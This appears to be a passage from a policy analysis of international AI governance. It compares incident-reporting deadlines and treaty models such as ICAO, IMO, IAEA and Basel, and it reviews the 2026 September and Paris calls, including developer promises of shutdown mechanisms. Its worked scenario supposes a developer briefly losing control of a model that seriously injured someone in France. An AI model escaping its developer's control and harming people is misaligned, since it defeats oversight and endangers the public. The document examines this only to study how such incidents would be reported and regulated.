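A legal duty to report may not make reports prompt. Services Australia, which runs the breached portal, must notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches. Auditors found that 117 of its 165 notices between 2018–19 and 2024–25, or 71%, came at least 50 days after it learned of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI, which had no duty to report, took at most 40 days.

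### Decision C on day 10

In decision C, the joint body's rule gives developers 72 hours to report. Suppose that in 2027 a large developer discovers that it briefly lost control of a model, which seriously injured someone in France. The danger has passed. The developer has signed the EU code, and it reports to the joint body and every relevant authority on day 10.

| Source of the duty | Deadline | Is day 10 in time? | Possible consequence |
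|---|---|---|---|
| Members' agreement | 72 hours | No, seven days late | Whatever sanction the contract sets |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Yes | None for lateness |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, seven days late | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU code of practice | 15 days | Yes | None for lateness |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Probably, if the developer was investigating | A fine if the AI Office proves undue delay |

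Small changes in the facts would alter these answers. If the model still threatened someone's life, California's limit would be 24 hours and the developer would be nine days late. If the injured person had died, the report would arrive on the last day the code allows. If the model had only copied statistics from a government portal, as in Australia, California and New York would probably not require a report. The code might require one within five days if the breach was serious enough. The members' agreement could clearly cover the incident if it used a broad definition.

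A penalty for lateness can also discourage a developer from reporting at all. Suppose the agreement charges $100,000 a day. A developer that reports seven days late owes $700,000, but if it says nothing it may have only a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $14 million ($700,000 / 0.05) for reporting to be cheaper on average, even ignoring the lawsuits that a report might provoke.

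The joint body could follow the FAA and waive the daily charge for a developer that reports an incident before anyone else discovers it. But it cannot waive New York's penalty, and a report dated day 10 would help the state's attorney general prove that the developer had missed the deadline. Only the state could promise not to use the report that way.

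## What treaty-based agencies can and cannot bind

The developer that reported its incident on day 10 was on time in California and late in New York. National governments could agree on a single deadline by treaty and create an agency to receive the reports. Such an agency would be an intergovernmental organisation, a body that states create, normally through a treaty that defines its powers. The treaty would bind the states that joined it, but a developer would normally have no duty under it until its own government put the rules into national law.

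### The Reparation for Injuries opinion

In September 1948, members of the militant group Lehi shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation, but it was unclear whether an organisation could bring a claim against a state. The UN Charter did not say that the UN was a person in international law, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim.

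In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could claim reparation for injuries to its agents. It reasoned that the UN could not do the work its members had given it without having rights and duties, and that it also had any powers essential to its duties, even if its Charter did not state them. Israel had not yet joined the UN, but the Court held that the fifty founding states, then most of the world's states, could create a legal person that non-members also had to recognise. Israel paid the UN $54,628 in reparation in 1950.

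The Court said that the UN was not a state, let alone a "super-State". Being able to bring a claim did not give the UN the power to issue orders. The General Assembly and the Security Council are part of the same legal person, yet the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to governments, while the Charter requires every member to carry out the Council's decisions. Even when the Council orders a company's assets frozen, banks comply because national or EU law requires them to.

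Companies cannot create a treaty-based organisation by signing an agreement, even if a government signs too. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil* (1952), the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was a contract, not a treaty. The airlines' trade association, IATA, is a corporation set up by an act of Canada's parliament, although its members operate worldwide. SAFA would likewise exist under some country's domestic law.

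A few treaty bodies do deal with companies directly. EU regulations bind companies without a national statute because the member states transferred an unusual amount of power to the EU. The International Seabed Authority signs contracts with mining companies to explore the deep ocean floor, but each company needs a member state to sponsor it. The United States never joined the treaty that created the Authority, and in 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts with the Authority, applied for American permits to mine instead. An AI agency that contracted with developers would have the same weakness if a country with frontier developers stayed out of its treaty.

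### Aviation standards and the right to differ

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) shows how a standard normally travels from a treaty body to a company. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, it takes four steps:

1. ICAO's Council, made up of elected member states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote.
2. The standard takes effect after at least three months unless most member states disapprove.
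3. A state that will not follow it notifies ICAO of the difference. For an amended standard, it has 60 days from adoption.
4. The other states write the standard into their own rules, and their aviation authorities enforce those rules against airlines.

ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and a state can file a difference to declare that its rules depart from an ICAO standard. But other states may then refuse to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the requirements behind them fall below ICAO's minimum. The US Federal Aviation Administration also checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any until September 2023, regardless of how safe each airline was.

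The destination country can refuse an aircraft arriving from abroad, but an AI model can serve foreign customers from a data centre at home. Other countries would therefore have to regulate the model's sale or use before its home country's departure from an international standard affected the developer.

### Shipping rules and private inspectors

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used to have trouble changing its rules. Amendments to its 1960 safety convention needed the express acceptance of two-thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force. Governments mostly didn't object to the amendments but never got round to formally accepting them.

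The 1974 convention, known as SOLAS, reversed the default for most technical amendments. An amendment counts as accepted on a set date, at least a year after the IMO circulates it, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later, except for states that objected in time. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to bring a new security code into force about 18 months after adopting it.

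An AI treaty could copy this, although 18 months is longer than some models remain at the frontier. If drafters based the threshold on computing power instead of tonnage, the United States, which hosts most of the largest AI clusters, could probably block any amendment by itself.

Each ship is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. Many flag states have too few inspectors, so they authorise private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, to inspect ships and issue the certificates that SOLAS requires. A society's refusal to issue a certificate has legal force because the flag state delegated that power to it. But the shipowner pays the society and can switch to another one or register the ship in another country.

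The *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker certified by the Italian society RINA, broke up off Brittany in 1999 and polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast. RINA claimed Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted on Malta's behalf. The French courts held that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the case, and its conviction for pollution became final in 2012.

Ports provide a second check because they can inspect foreign ships and detain dangerous ones. They must not treat ships from countries outside the treaty more favourably than members' ships. A shipowner that registers in a country that never accepted the rules must therefore still follow them to use most of the world's ports.

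If governments authorised SAFA to test models as they authorise classification societies to inspect ships, its certificates could have legal force in many countries. Each government would still have to respect its own constitutional limits on delegation. Countries where a developer has customers would need a power over foreign models like the one port states have over foreign ships, because otherwise the developer could choose the country with the most lenient tester.

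### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes further than ICAO or the IMO because its own staff inspect industrial sites. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. Each then signs a safeguards agreement that requires it to report its nuclear material and let inspectors check the reports with measurements, seals and cameras.

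The company that runs a reactor is not a party to the safeguards agreement. It has to admit inspectors because national law requires it to. The United States, as a recognised nuclear power, did not have to accept safeguards but volunteered many of its civilian sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations require licence holders to admit the inspectors.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who informs its Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to correct the violation and can report the state to the Security Council. In September 2005 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. It reported Iran to the Council the following February, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, about 15 months after the finding. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty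 a few weeks later.

The part of the IAEA most worth copying for AI is its inspectors' ability to verify facts inside a foreign company's plant without depending entirely on that company's government. This is narrower than the strong powers politicians usually have in mind when they propose an "IAEA for AI", as they often do. Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of counting a physical material, about 8 kilograms of which is needed for a bomb in the case of plutonium. A developer can copy model weights in minutes, so AI inspectors would probably have to count chips or monitor how data centres used them, and neither method would directly measure whether a model was dangerous.

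### Bank rules without a treaty

Bank regulators have achieved a good deal of uniformity without a treaty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It has no legal personality, and the Bank for International Settlements, an intergovernmental organisation, hosts its secretariat. The Committee's charter states that its decisions "do not have legal force".

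In 2010 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's core capital, mainly shareholders' money, should equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The EU put this into a regulation in 2013, and US agencies adopted similar rules the same year. A French bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets must therefore hold at least €4.5 billion of such capital, plus various buffers. If it falls short, it has broken EU law, and its supervisor can act without relying on the Basel agreement.

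The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation more broadly for the G20 countries. Since 2013 it has been an association under Swiss law, so it is a legal person, unlike the Committee. That status does not make its decisions binding, because its charter also says that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Each year the FSB lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

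The arrangement works partly because the people who agree on a standard in Basel work for agencies that can already write binding rules. Governments can still deviate from the standard. In 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and no penalty followed. The Committee finished further reforms in 2017, but the United States had still not adopted them in 2024, when the Federal Reserve said it would scale back its first proposal for implementing them after banks had campaigned against it.

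For AI, the nearest counterpart to the Basel Committee would be a network of government AI institutes, most of which can test models but cannot regulate anyone. If CAISI's director agreed on a cyber test with his British and Japanese colleagues, CAISI would have no power to impose it. The European Commission's AI Office would be better placed because it already enforces the AI Act.

### Seats for companies

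Developers could take part in an intergovernmental organisation without controlling it. At the IMO, shipowners' associations can attend meetings and submit papers but cannot vote, and SAFA could seek a similar advisory role. Companies can also work through their own governments. Stan notes that OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a push for global standards on self-improving AI systems.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lets companies join as "sector members" for a fee. Their engineers help draft its voluntary technical standards, and companies can comment on a draft before approval. Only states can vote on the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that divides up radio frequencies. SpaceX, for example, needs the US government to file at the ITU for its satellite frequencies. This split would suit AI rather well, with companies helping write the hacking tasks and governments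 deciding the consequences of failing them.

Employers can vote at the International Labour Organization (ILO). Every country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and each votes independently. Employers therefore have a quarter of the votes and cannot pass anything by themselves. The conference can adopt a labour convention by a two-thirds majority, but the convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so the employers' delegates' votes do not bind companies.

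An AI version would need an equivalent of the workers. Trade unions have members and elections, but the people a cyberattack might harm have no elected representative. Most countries also have no frontier developer, so their industry delegates would speak for companies that buy AI. Google and OpenAI might have less influence than they would as sector members.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

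*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not firms or individual AI projects. It would set minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI and check whether each country met them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The scheme would not cover military AI.

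The organisation could be fairly small, because national regulators would test models and license developers. It would need less access to companies' secrets than an agency that inspected every laboratory. A government would have a reason to join even if it didn't much care about AI risk, since its exporters would lose customers if it stayed out. The Mexican airlines' experience suggests that such pressure can work.

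Breaches would be difficult to detect because customs officers can check where a ship is registered, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a product. The scheme might work better for direct access to models, which leaves records with cloud providers and payment companies.

Trade law raises a further problem, which a dispute over shrimp illustrates. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against how the United States applied the ban, partly because it excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught with turtle-safe nets. The Appellate Body accepted the system in 2001, after the United States made it more flexible. An AI scheme would be easier to defend if a careful developer in an uncertified country could qualify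 separately, but that would bring back some of the company-level checks the proposal was designed to avoid.

The most serious obstacle is the United States. If it remained uncertified, other countries would have to shut out goods made with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which few could manage. They would be tempted to certify it whatever its laws. The proposal therefore looks more useful for stopping a small country from becoming a haven for reckless developers than for disciplining the countries where those developers are now.

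Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, doubt that a powerful new institution is feasible while the leading states are rivals, and would rather strengthen the existing patchwork of organisations. Responding to the call for a global institution in September 2026, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that negotiations would take years while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and computer crime laws now. Governments can do that while they negotiate, but he is right that a draft treaty would be a poor excuse for leaving those laws unused.

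### The September statement

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the call that Spielkamp was criticising. The copy on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the Dutch government's version a day later had 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

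The statement contains requests, not commitments. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by outsiders with enough access. It doesn't say who would make the testing mandatory, and a company can usually drop a rule it imposes on itself. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

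Some press accounts made the statement sound stronger than it is. cash.ch described an institution that would set binding standards, but the word "binding" isn't in the statement, and a power to convene states is much weaker than a power to stop a release. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) more accurately reported that the statement creates no agency, threshold or testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate all of these.

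### The Paris call

The Paris call of 9 November goes further in one respect, because developers signed it alongside governments. The states that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four non-profits as signatories. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit, so only two of SAFA's three planners are signatories.

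ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives a full account of the promises:

- Developers will publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts to evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and set up ways to shut a model down.
- Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
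- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models. Signatories will put results that are not sensitive in a public repository.
- The signatories will improve early warnings and incident reports, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

These promises are more specific than the September statement but no better enforced. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks effective enforcement. A promise to have a shutdown mechanism also leaves open who decides when to use it.

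Countries that attended the meeting do not necessarily want common rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, Libnanews reports. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. A G20 agreement could follow the FSB's approach, in which governments make a political promise and national regulators turn it into rules where they have the power to do so.

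The Paris promises could still become legally binding within a country if its government wrote the common evaluation framework into its purchasing contracts or a statute. A customer misled by a developer's public promise might also have a claim under consumer law.

### Decision A under a treaty

Suppose 60 countries, including the United States, have joined a treaty that creates an AI agency. The treaty says a model that fails a cyber test must stay off the market for 30 days. A Californian developer's model fails, and the developer plans to release it tomorrow.

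If Congress has put the rule into a statute, an American official can order the delay at once. The treaty then helps mainly because the developer knows that its foreign rivals face the same rule. If Congress has not, the release may put the United States in breach of the treaty, but a judge in California would probably have no grounds to stop it.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not enforceable law at home because Congress had not implemented it. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, a few months later. British courts also generally need an act of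 Parliament before they will enforce a treaty.

The treaty model affects what the agency can do after the failed test, but under every model another authority has to issue the order to the developer.

| Model | What the international body can do | Who can make the developer wait |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Adopt the 30-day rule in advance; a state can file a difference | A national regulator whose law contains the rule |
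| IMO | Bring the rule into force unless enough states object | The developer's home state, a private tester it has authorised, or a state where the developer sells |
| IAEA | Inspect, then report a violation to its board and the Security Council | The home state, under its own law |
| Basel Committee | Agree on a rule without legal force | A national regulator that has adopted it |
| Trager and colleagues' organisation | Withdraw the country's certificate if its oversight is too weak | The home regulator; other countries can restrict trade later |
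| Paris call | Nothing; the signatories are only studying a cooperation mechanism | Nobody, unless national law already provides for it |

None of these bodies could deal with an individual model in 30 days unless national officials already had the necessary powers. Withdrawing a country's certificate might take months, and exporters that had nothing to do with the model would bear part of the cost. They might press their government to tighten its rules before the next release.

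Other members could protect their own markets without waiting for the United States to act. If French law contained the 30-day rule, a French regulator could forbid the developer to offer the model in France. That would work reasonably well for a model running on the developer's own servers, because the developer could refuse French customers. If the developer published the weights instead, people in France could download them from an American website before the regulator acted.
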